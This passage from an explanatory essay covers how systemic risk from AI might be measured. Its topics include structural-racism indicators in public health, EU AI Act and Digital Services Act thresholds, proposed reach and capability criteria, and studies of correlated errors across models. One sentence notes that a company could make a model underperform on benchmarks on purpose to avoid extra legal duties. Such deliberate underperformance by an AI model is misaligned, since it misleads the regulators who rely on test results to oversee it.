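Public-health researchers had to deal with a broader concept, structural racism. *Measuring Structural Racism and Its Association with Racial Disparities in Firearm Homicide* uses a common definition, which covers all the ways societies foster racial discrimination through systems that reinforce one another, such as housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. As with structural risk from AI, the harm does not depend on one malicious person.

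The most common indicator is residential segregation, often measured by the dissimilarity index, which is the share of one group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same racial mix as the wider area. Suppose a county has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white residents in two neighbourhoods. If 700 Black and 300 white residents live in the first, 400 Black residents would have to move to the second to make the mix even, so the index is 40 per cent.

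*Structural Racism and HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Use in the Nationwide US* also measures segregation by clustering (whether minority neighbourhoods are next to one another) and by how much physical space the minority group occupies. A county whose Black neighbourhoods are scattered would score high on dissimilarity but low on clustering.

Imprisonment is another common indicator, and researchers have to choose whether to compare Black and white rates by their ratio or their difference. Suppose one state imprisons 1,200 of every 100,000 Black residents and 300 of every 100,000 white residents, while another imprisons 2,000 and 1,000. The first state ranks worse by ratio (4 versus 2), but the second ranks worse by difference (1,000 versus 900).

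Studies of a single health problem often rely on one or two such indicators. *Structural racism as a leading cause of racial disparities in breast cancer*, a systematic review, found at least 14 studies that measured segregation and eight that measured redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Only one study covered education, political participation, imprisonment and unemployment together. None examined whether structural discrimination in access to health care affected breast cancer outcomes.

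A wider review, *Study designs, measures and indexes used in studying the structural racism*, covers research in high-income countries from 2000 to 2022. It describes a dispute between researchers who prefer to measure a single domain, such as housing, and those who want an index that covers several. It treats the variety of indexes as a sign that researchers have not agreed on which suits the subject best.

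*What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It* argues that segregation or imprisonment alone measures racism within only one institution. Under its definition, a measure of structural racism has to capture how several institutions interact. Researchers who prefer to measure one domain at a time also have practical reasons, because a single indicator is easier to interpret and points to something a government could change.

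Researchers usually respond to the objection with composite scores. *Racism and racial disparities in firearm violence* describes one that Mesic and colleagues developed for US states. It covers segregation and the gaps between Black and white residents in education, economic status, imprisonment and employment. According to *Using a Latent Variable Method to Develop a Composite, Multidimensional Measure*, several teams have built composites for states and counties by averaging indicators.

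However, an average does not capture interaction between systems. Suppose two states are scored from 0 to 10 on housing and employment, where 10 is the most unequal. One scores 5 on both, and the other scores 9 on housing and 1 on employment, so both average 5. If inequality in one system makes inequality in the other more harmful, the two states should not get the same score. Multiplying the scores would give 25 for the first and 9 for the second. Researchers who adopt a composite because institutions reinforce one another still have to build that claim into the formula and test it. The latent-variable method for cities instead treats the indicators as imperfect signs of an unobserved common factor, and estimates that factor from how the indicators vary together. But as the financial results show, indicators that move together do not always predict the harm that matters.

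Keeping indicators separate lets researchers see how each one relates to an outcome. *What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It* describes an early study in which Maeve Wallace and colleagues compared infant mortality across US states with racial inequality in education, household income, employment, imprisonment and youth detention. Greater inequality in unemployment was associated with a 5 per cent increase in Black infant mortality, and less inequality in education with a reduction of about 10 per cent. None of the five indicators was associated with white infant mortality.

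The result for white infants makes the study more convincing. If the indicators had merely picked out states with poor hospitals, white infants should have died more often there too. The comparison can't rule out every other explanation, since some conditions that the indicators don't measure might affect only Black families. The study also supports the practical case for separate indicators, because a combined score would have hidden the difference between the education and unemployment results.

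Public health has not settled on a standard measure of structural racism. *Racism and Older Black Americans' Health*, another systematic review, found no widely tested and validated tool that measures it comprehensively. The review also notes that some researchers use "institutional racism" and "structural racism" interchangeably, while others insist that they differ. Groos and colleagues, quoted in the study of firearm homicide, suggest that there may never be a single best measure, but still want measures that other researchers can replicate.

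Public-health researchers have more places to study than economists do, but the outcome they use is less directly tied to the concept they want to measure. Economists count a recession as part of the harm from a financial breakdown, whereas infant mortality is one possible effect of structural racism and has many other causes. If an indicator of structural racism failed to predict infant mortality, the indicator might be wrong, or racism might cause other harms instead. Composite indicators can also mix causes with effects. A racial gap in unemployment, for example, may contribute to poor health, but it may also result from discrimination in schools.

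### What AI researchers can borrow

The comparison behind CoVaR would work for some AI systems with little change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many hospitals use the same AI model to schedule patients. On normal days, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes involve delays for 3 per cent of patients across the region. When the model is unavailable, the figure is 11 per cent. The difference of 8 percentage points measures how much worse the region's worst outcomes are when the model is unavailable. As with banks, it would not prove that the model caused the delays, because a power cut could both stop the model and delay patients directly.

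SRISK's approach could be used to measure what an organisation would lack in an emergency. If an office needs to handle at least 80 urgent cases a day and its staff could manage only 60 without AI, the shortfall is 20. The calculation is easy, but someone has to set the minimum of 80. Brownlees and Engle could use a capital requirement of 8 per cent because banking already has rules about how much capital is prudent. Few organisations have an agreed minimum for how much work their staff should still be able to do without AI.

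Economists can also add up shortfalls across banks because they are all measured in money. No common unit covers a wrongly rejected job application, a delayed operation and a civil servant's loss of influence. Hacker and colleagues point out that financial markets, though complex, have relatively well-defined rules and quantities of capital, while the connections between AI systems are more opaque. They also report the criticism that EU law applies the term "systemic risk" to AI more out of caution about an uncertain future than because of an identified threat to a clearly defined system. Unless the system is defined, researchers can't specify what its breakdown would look like.

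The largest gap is the lack of repeated crises. Giglio and colleagues had US data from 1946 to 2011, and could drop the years after 2007 to check that their results did not depend on the last crisis. Companies have used large language models widely for only a few years, and AI has not caused a series of comparable society-wide breakdowns.

Researchers who test many indicators against a single crisis will almost certainly find one that seems to work, even if all of them are useless. Suppose a useless indicator is high one quarter in five, purely by chance. It has a 20 per cent chance of being high just before a single crisis, but a less than 1 per cent chance of being high before each of three crises. If researchers try 19 such indicators, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one is high just before a single crisis is about 99 per cent. The chance that at least one is high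 before all three is about 14 per cent.

Smaller failures could partly fill the gap. AI services sometimes go down, and researchers could check whether organisations that score high on an indicator of dependence suffer more during these outages. They could fit the indicator to some outages and test it on later ones. But a large failure may not behave like a small one, since organisations that can help one another during a local outage can't do so if all of them are affected. Economists face a similar problem. Brownlees and Engle estimate a bank's losses in a crisis by simulating market returns with a model fitted to past returns, most of which come from ordinary days.

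Researchers could also compare regions or agencies that adopted AI at different speeds, as public-health researchers compare states. This other option does not require a crisis. They should also look for an equivalent of white infant mortality, an outcome that should stay the same if their explanation is right. For example, if AI is reducing officials' influence over benefit decisions, an indicator of that loss should not change in the same way in departments that don't use AI. A similar change there would suggest a different cause, such as budget cuts or a new government.

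Both methods depend on records of who uses which system and what happens afterwards. Listed banks publish accounts, and investors put a price on their shares every trading day. Health researchers can use official records of births, deaths and imprisonment. An organisation's use of AI leaves no comparable public record, and many of the harms, such as a gradual loss of influence, do not appear in any official register.

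## What does EU law count when it counts systemic risk?

European Union law fills part of this gap by making technology companies report a few things they can count themselves. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on society, but the main number that determines whether the extra duties apply is the amount of computation used to train the model.

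### The definition, clause by clause

The definition in Article 3(65) has four parts. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read "specific".

On the strictest reading, the category of risk must be new to the most advanced models. Very little would qualify, since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the loosest reading, the risk only has to come from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models have it too. Almost any harm from a chatbot would then qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this broad, but they conclude that a middle reading fits the rest of the Act best, where a risk qualifies if its probability and severity, taken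 together, make it significantly greater in the most advanced models.

The middle reading can exclude a serious harm because older models cause it too. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found rates of hallucination (false or misleading information in a model's output) of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for its successor, GPT-4. Because the rate fell, hallucination does not seem specific to advanced models, although people may be more likely to believe a falsehood when it is well written. If, to use invented numbers, readers acted on one in ten false answers from the older model and one in five from the newer one, then for every 100 answers they would act on 4 false ones from the older model and about 6 from the newer one. Applying the definition would therefore require studying how readers respond to false answers as well as how often models produce them.

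The second part of the definition requires "a significant impact on the Union market". If this means only economic impact, it fits badly with harms such as discrimination, which violates people's rights whether or not it affects trade. Hacker and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute the EU's market, so a serious violation should count, though they would prefer to delete the phrase. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, thinks the phrase may make little difference, because large risks to society usually affect the market indirectly. Neither interpretation includes a numerical threshold for "significant".

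Under the third part, this impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Palumbo points out that this last item is so broad that the list excludes almost nothing.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning across the companies that build products on a model. A flaw that 500 companies copy into their products could meet this condition. The four parts form what Adcock and Collier call a systematised concept, though a loose one, and officials still need an indicator for it.

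### The numbers in the Act

Article 51 provides two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. The first applies to models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold refers to the total number of individual calculations, such as multiplications, not to the speed of the computer.

Engineers often estimate this total with a rule of thumb:

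training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the text raises this to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A company can therefore estimate before training starts whether its model will exceed the threshold.

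Under the second route, the European Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy. The Commission must also presume a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it must consider the number of registered end-users. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives a threshold of one million end-users, but the annex sets no figure for them.

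Carey also notes that the Act does not explain how to weigh these criteria. The number of business users is a rough guide to reach. A bank that uses a model to answer 50 million customers counts as one business user, while ten thousand bakeries that use it to write menus would meet the threshold.

A company whose model passes the computation threshold must notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. Lawyers can disagree about what the company must show. Read literally, Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), because otherwise even an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk. If they are right, computation is evidence for only the first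 of the definition's four parts.

Carey reports that about 25 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025. A threshold ten times lower would have covered at least 63 models in December 2024.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in its Digital Services Act of 2022, without defining it. Article 34 of that law instead lists four groups of risks that very large online platforms and search engines must assess at least once a year:

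- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being

A platform or search engine counts as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must assess its risks, take steps to reduce them, and have outside auditors check its work. The number of users only determines who has these duties and doesn't measure how much harm a platform does. A platform with 46 million users has the same basic duties as one with 300 million.

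Hacker and colleagues think this law handles systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. It covers an old platform for as long as the platform keeps its users. Under the AI Act, a model could lose its systemic-risk status because a competitor released a better one and it was no longer among the most advanced, even if people went on using it exactly as before and the risk was the same.

The Digital Services Act's own measurement problem begins once a platform has qualified. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a toolkit for assessing effects on fundamental rights, reports that methods for assessing systemic risk under the law are missing. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that turning the law's broad risk categories into decisions requires value judgements. For example, a platform that removes more doubtful posts before an election may reduce the risk to voting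 but increase the risk to free expression, and how it should balance the two is partly a question of values.

The two laws overlap when a platform incorporates an AI model. Under the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), a platform that meets its duties under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the matching duties for the model, unless significant new risks appear. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the company assesses the model and the platform together, since a recommendation algorithm can show one biased output to millions of people. They reported in 2026 that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search service under the Digital Services Act.

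### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Once a model qualifies under the AI Act, its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives most of the detail on how to do this. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

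The Code repeats the Act's broad list of protected interests and then specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also describes features that can make a risk more serious, such as fast escalation, compounding effects and damage that is hard to reverse. Another is dependence on reach, but companies have to judge it case by case.

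Discrimination is not among the Code's four specified risks. A company must still consider fundamental rights when it identifies risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will have much effect in practice. The Commission seems to interpret the duties more broadly. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, a Brussels Times report of the Commission's statement on the start of enforcement, lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four.

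Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists supports this work. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Incidents indicate harm much more directly than training computation does, but they become known only after something has gone wrong.

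The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, and Hacker and colleagues described it in 2026 as already under scrutiny for revision. One reason is that developers can now improve a model by letting it do more computation when it answers a question, which doesn't necessarily add to the total used in training.

### Counting the people who use a model

In 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published studies by outside experts. Several propose other things to count. The studies give the experts' views and do not bind the Commission.

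Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, start from one way widespread use could cause harm. Chatbots influence what information people see and how it is framed. A slight bias may hardly matter in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use the same model. The bias might be political, as when a model regularly argues against regulating AI, or cultural, as when it treats American customs as normal everywhere. Even a fairly simple model could have this effect if enough people used it.

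Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". They support this with plausible examples and the fact that many people use these models, but they don't measure any change in users' opinions.

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model by sending it an input and getting a response. Reading an AI-written article or having a spam filter sort your email does not count. If such indirect contact counted, nearly every internet user would be within the reach of every major model, and the count would not distinguish between models.

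This exclusion makes reach easier to count but leaves out many of the people a model can harm. If an employer used a general-purpose model to screen 10,000 job applicants, only the recruiters would count as users. Röttger and colleagues also leave out harms from AI use in general, such as job losses, because the Act regulates individual models. And they set aside models used in critical settings such as hospitals, where a few users might be enough to cause serious harm.

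Each month, companies that make a model available would report three numbers:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests
- for services without registration, the internet addresses that did so
- customers who did so through a programming interface, which lets other software use the model

The third number can greatly understate how many people use a model, because one customer may run an app with millions of users. The app's operator would therefore report its own users, and regulators would add up the reports for each model. Suppose a model has 20 million users on its developer's website and 5 million through another company's app, and 1 million people use both. Regulators would count 25 million, plus one for the app's operator, although only 24 million people use the model. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to have little effect overall.

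They reject public figures such as downloads and search volume, which measure popularity and are easy to manipulate. Surveys would not work well either, because people may know they use ChatGPT but not which model and version.

Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds. A company would have to report only if it served enough users, probably in the thousands, which they guess would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would be relevant to its classification only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. Nobody has the data to choose either figure well, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months first. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

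Röttger and colleagues' own account of the harm also depends on how biased a model is, which the user count does not measure. If a model with 100 million users changes the opinion of one user in 1,000, it changes 100,000 people's opinions. If a more biased model with 10 million users changes the opinion of one in 50, it changes 200,000. A regulator who ranked the two by reach would wrongly put the first model above the second. The count is more defensible as a way to choose which models to test for bias, and they present it as one criterion among several.

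### Scoring capabilities and testing for danger

Another of the studies, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), proposes using test results instead of guessing a model's capabilities from computation. It would combine scores from several benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The weights would come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached a threshold based on a reference model that regulators would choose.

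Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models similarly, which helps here because the aim is a single score for general capability. But a company could make its model underperform on purpose to avoid the extra duties, and benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models once they all score near the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss ways to deter deliberate underperformance and propose updating the method every six months.

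*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining a model's capability score with tests of harmful behaviour, such as whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack, because a capable model is not necessarily dangerous. Many models fail one existing test, AI Luminate, more than 10 per cent of the time. But Vanschoren describes such tests as immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control, and Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often give conflicting results.

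Vanschoren would test models in two stages to save money. Every model would take a fairly cheap capability test that also checks for signs of manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored above a threshold, showed any of these signs or were meant for high-risk uses would take the full safety tests. This conflicts with one of Vanschoren's reasons for safety tests, that they can find dangerous models of modest ability. A model that was poor at most tasks but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon might never reach the tests that would reveal this danger.

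### Two models under each rule

Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of criterion matters. The "large model" has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer gives access only to 2,000 people at 40 companies. The "popular model" has 30 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, which took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Each month 100 million people in the EU use it directly, and it has 60,000 registered business users.

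For the capability score, suppose the analysis gives weights of 0.3 to knowledge, 0.3 to science, 0.2 to mathematics and 0.2 to programming. The large model scores 88, 80, 90 and 94, for a total of 87.2. The popular model scores 70, 50, 70 and 85, for a total of 67. Suppose also that the regulators set the thresholds at 80 for capability and 10 million users for reach.

| Criterion | Large model | Popular model |
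|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | Yes | No |
| At least 10,000 registered business users | No | Yes |
| More than 10 million direct users (proposed) | No | Yes |
| Capability score of at least 80 (proposed) | Yes | No |
| Capability test, then safety tests (proposed) | Depends on the safety tests | No, unless it raises a warning or has a high-risk use |
| 45 million monthly users (Digital Services Act) | No | Only through a very large platform or search engine |

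Criteria based on computation or capability select the large model, while those based on users select the popular one. The last row differs because the Digital Services Act applies to services rather than models. A search engine with 100 million users would qualify whichever model it used, but the popular model would not qualify by itself.

The popular model's status under current law is uncertain. It has six times as many business users as the annex requires, so the Commission would have to presume that it has a high impact on the market. One recital also allows systemic risk to arise from either high-impact capabilities or reach, which is part of why Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues read this to mean that a model without those capabilities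 cannot meet the definition, however many users it has.

The large model resembles Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced that it would restrict Mythos to vetted partners because the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to Mondaq's article. A test based only on reach would miss a model like that, which could be dangerous even with very few users because one attacker who obtained it might damage many systems.

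### Three criticisms of the legal concept

Carey argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. "High-impact" refers to whatever the most advanced models can do, so its meaning changes as developers release better ones. The computation threshold is more precise, but lawmakers based it on models that already existed, and any revision will also lag behind the technology.

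Carey uses an example from fisheries to show how scientific assumptions can become fixed in law. EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets rested on the idea that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Experts later questioned this, because repeatedly removing the largest fish can harm a stock's genetic make-up. Inspectors could measure a net exactly, but that did not show that the rule protected the fish.

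Carey also objects that the Act leaves much of the meaning of systemic risk to the Code of Practice, which AI companies helped to shape. Companies may favour risks that they can model technically, and Carey points out that a draft of the Code moved fundamental rights to a secondary list. The drafters, however, said they did this to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act's own definition is limited to such risks, so the change alone doesn't show that companies narrowed the concept.

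Carey's third point is about the gap between models and the systems built on them. Suppose a small company builds a counselling app on a model whose provider already has the extra duties. People encounter the model's failings through the app, but unless the app falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories, its maker mainly has to disclose its use of AI. Carey concedes that imposing the full duties on every such company could overwhelm small businesses.

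Hacker and colleagues want a broader concept of systemic risk, with four criteria. They ask how large and widespread the harm would be, whether it would damage society beyond the sum of individual harms, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether it could spread unpredictably through connected systems. Such risks can arise at four levels:

- **One model.** An error in a widely used model spreads to hundreds of products.
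- **Several models.** Different models fail together because they have similar data or designs.
- **A model and a platform.** A social network's algorithm spreads a chatbot's harmful output.
- **A model and an institution.** Police software trained on biased records keeps sending officers to the same districts.

The AI Act's counts apply to one model at a time, so they are poorly suited to the other three levels. If ten models shared a flaw and each had 9 million users, with no overlap, the flaw would reach 90 million people without any model passing a threshold of 10 million.

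But the four criteria are much harder to apply than a count, because Hacker and colleagues give no cut-offs and do not specify how many criteria a risk must meet. Using the framework, they conclude that large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage can all be systemic, but they exclude isolated errors, such as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder.

Even precise criteria might not make experts agree. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, whose argument Hacker and colleagues summarise, call this the "convergence problem". They argue that researchers in different disciplines can have good reasons for modelling a systemic risk differently, but their models may be incompatible, and regulators have no principled way to reconcile them. For example, three experts might assess political bias in a chatbot. A computer scientist might find that 30 per cent of its answers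 favour one party. A social scientist might survey users and find no change in how they vote. A lawyer might argue that secretly steering voters violates their rights whether or not it works. All three may have done good work and still give a regulator different answers about whether the risk is serious.

### A trigger for duties and a measure of risk

These criticisms are strongest if 10²⁵ operations or 45 million users is meant to measure risk. A threshold can also serve as a trigger, a rule that determines who has legal duties. A minimum driving age works this way. Some 16-year-olds would drive more safely than some adults, and turning 18 doesn't make someone mature, but a police officer can check a driver's date of birth at the roadside, which isn't possible with maturity.

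The advantage of a crude trigger is that companies and regulators can check it easily and will usually get the same answer. The three experts who disagreed about the chatbot would all agree on its number of users. A company can also predict whether the rule will cover it. Despite their criticisms, Hacker and colleagues accept thresholds for computation, capability or company size as legitimate ways to provide clarity, spare small firms and concentrate enforcement. They object that the AI Act includes such thresholds in its definition of systemic risk, which implies that less advanced models can't pose any. They want the law to define systemic risk broadly and specify separately which models have extra duties.

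A trigger can still select models poorly. Suppose there are 200 general-purpose models, 20 of which pose a serious systemic risk, and a full assessment costs €2 million per model. Assessing all 200 would cost €400 million. If a trigger selects 25 models, including 15 of the serious ones, the cost falls to €50 million, but ten models are assessed unnecessarily and five dangerous ones are missed. Whether the savings justify missing those five depends on how much harm they could do. A trigger therefore has to catch the most dangerous models, but it doesn't have to rank all models by risk.

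Treating the trigger as a measure would mislead people most when they compare years. If the number of models above 10²⁵ operations rose from 25 to 50, that might only mean computing had become cheaper. If the Commission then raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the number would drop at once, even if the models and their use stayed the same. Neither the rise nor the drop would show whether Europeans faced more or less risk.

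Regulators could estimate how many dangerous models their threshold misses by fully assessing a random sample of the models below it. If several of these posed serious risks, regulators would have reason to lower the threshold or add another criterion, such as reach. They would still need to decide what a full assessment should measure, and would again face the disagreements that Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe.

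## Can the harm from many people relying on the same models be measured?

The AI Act's thresholds apply to one model at a time, so they can't detect a harm that appears only when several models fail the same person. Computer scientists have tried to measure that harm directly. Their best-known indicator, outcome homogenisation, compares how often all the systems fail the same person with how often this would happen if their errors were independent.

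### From a farming analogy to a ratio

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* to show that a shared algorithm can do damage even without a sudden shock like the disease in the farming analogy. When firms all adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall because they make the same mistakes, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any alternative each firm has.

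That result is about harm to the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the people whom the decisions affect and proposed this ratio:

outcome homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

A failure can be a wrong answer or, where there is no agreed right answer, a rejection. Suppose three lenders each use a model that rejects 10 per cent of applicants. If the models made independent decisions, all three would reject the same applicant in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. If the lenders' records show that all three rejected the same 2 per cent of applicants, the ratio of observed to expected joint rejections is 20. A ratio of 1 would mean that joint rejections were as common as expected from independent decisions.

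Inaccurate systems will leave more people with no success anywhere, even if they don't tend to fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used division to separate this tendency from accuracy.

They used it to test whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they trained models on US census data to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models on either the same people's records or different people's. In this and similar experiments, error rates were almost identical either way, but models trained on the same records generally had a higher ratio.

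Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects. For models that detected whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace, the ratio was highest when the researchers trained each model from scratch, contrary to their expectations. In language tasks, the ratio depended on how they adapted the foundation model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as evidence that wide use of one foundation model makes exclusion worse, but the experiments only partly support this.

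### Three commercial systems at a time

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognised spoken commands, facial emotions, or the sentiment of text. For each task, the study compared three systems on three or four datasets. In all 11 datasets, the three systems all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

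The published failure rates for two sets of spoken commands also reveal a problem with the ratio:

| | DIGIT | FLUENT |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of the three systems | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% |
| All three fail, if independent | 2.7% | 0.004% |
| All three fail, observed | 12.9% | 1% |
| Ratio | about 5 | about 260 |
| Share of the best system's failures that the other two also fail | about 60% | about 50% |

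The ratio is about 50 times higher for FLUENT, although joint failures are much rarer there and the systems' failures overlap to a similar degree. Most of the difference comes from FLUENT's low error rates. The ratio can reach 100 if three systems each fail in 10 per cent of cases, but only 4 if each fails in half of them.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues checked whether the social-group versions of their measure tracked accuracy, and found little or no correlation. This was a test of discriminant validity, but all the image systems in it performed the same two tasks, so it couldn't show what happens when researchers compare tasks with very different error rates, as in the table.

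The ratio can also rise when nobody is worse off. Suppose the three lenders improve their models so that each rejects only 5 per cent of applicants, but all three still reject the same 2 per cent. If their decisions were independent, all three would now reject 0.0125 per cent, so the ratio rises from 20 to 160. A regulator who rewarded low ratios would discourage an improvement that helped many applicants. The rise does show that the remaining rejections are more concentrated on the same people, but a study should report the 2 per cent alongside the ratio.

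Real improvements followed a similar pattern. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its error rate by 2.5 per cent on WAIMAI, one of the sentiment datasets. It corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but made 78 new errors on cases that the other two were already getting wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, only about 10 per cent of the gain went to cases that both other systems got wrong, although these made up 27 per cent of the cases that could have improved.

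### Language models that make the same mistakes

Similarity between two accurate models is hard to interpret because they will agree whenever both are right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong.

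One study used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues as models improve, institutions may gain less and less protection from choosing different suppliers.

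The random benchmark is too low, however, if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70 per cent of wrong answers go to one option and 15 per cent to each of the other two. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong answer 53.5 per cent of the time, not far below the observed 60 per cent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Researchers could compare the models with people who got the same questions wrong. If people chose the same options, the cause might be the questions. A mistake common among models but rare among people would point to something the models share.

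Models' errors also correlate on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, which fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 in calculations that limited the influence of a few extreme quantities. A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern by marking every model wrong at once, but removing the 5.5 per cent of answers that the researchers flagged as possibly faulty made little difference. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

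GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also made similar errors when forecasting events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research. The choice of questions also affects the result, because an unlikely event that does happen will make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

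Most of these studies compare models in pairs, which can hide the failures that matter most, those shared by all the models. Suppose three models each fail 10 per cent of cases, and each pair fails together on 1 per cent, as expected if their failures were independent. If it is the same 1 per cent for every pair, all three fail together ten times as often as independent models would. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that all the models compared failed together on 3.3 per cent of questions in one mix of benchmarks, whereas a standard calculation from the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11 per cent. According to the paper, its simplest way of calculating the correlation overstates this gap, and questions on which every model fails are rare enough to make the gap's size uncertain.

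### When some cases are hard for every model

The strongest objection to the ratio is that every system may fail on the same case, such as a blurred photograph, because the case is hard and not because the systems have anything in common. Toups and colleagues tested how far this could explain their results by dividing cases into easy and hard ones. For differences in difficulty to fit the data, about a quarter of cases would have to be about 3.5 times harder than average.

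On those figures, three models that each fail 10 per cent of cases would each fail 35 per cent of the hard quarter and about 1.7 per cent of the rest. If their errors are otherwise independent, all three fail together on 0.25 × 0.35³, or about 1.1 per cent, of all cases. That is about 11 times the 0.1 per cent expected when difficulty is ignored, even if the models share no component. If the observed rate is 2 per cent, a baseline that allows for difficulty reduces the ratio of observed to expected joint failures from 20 to less than 2.

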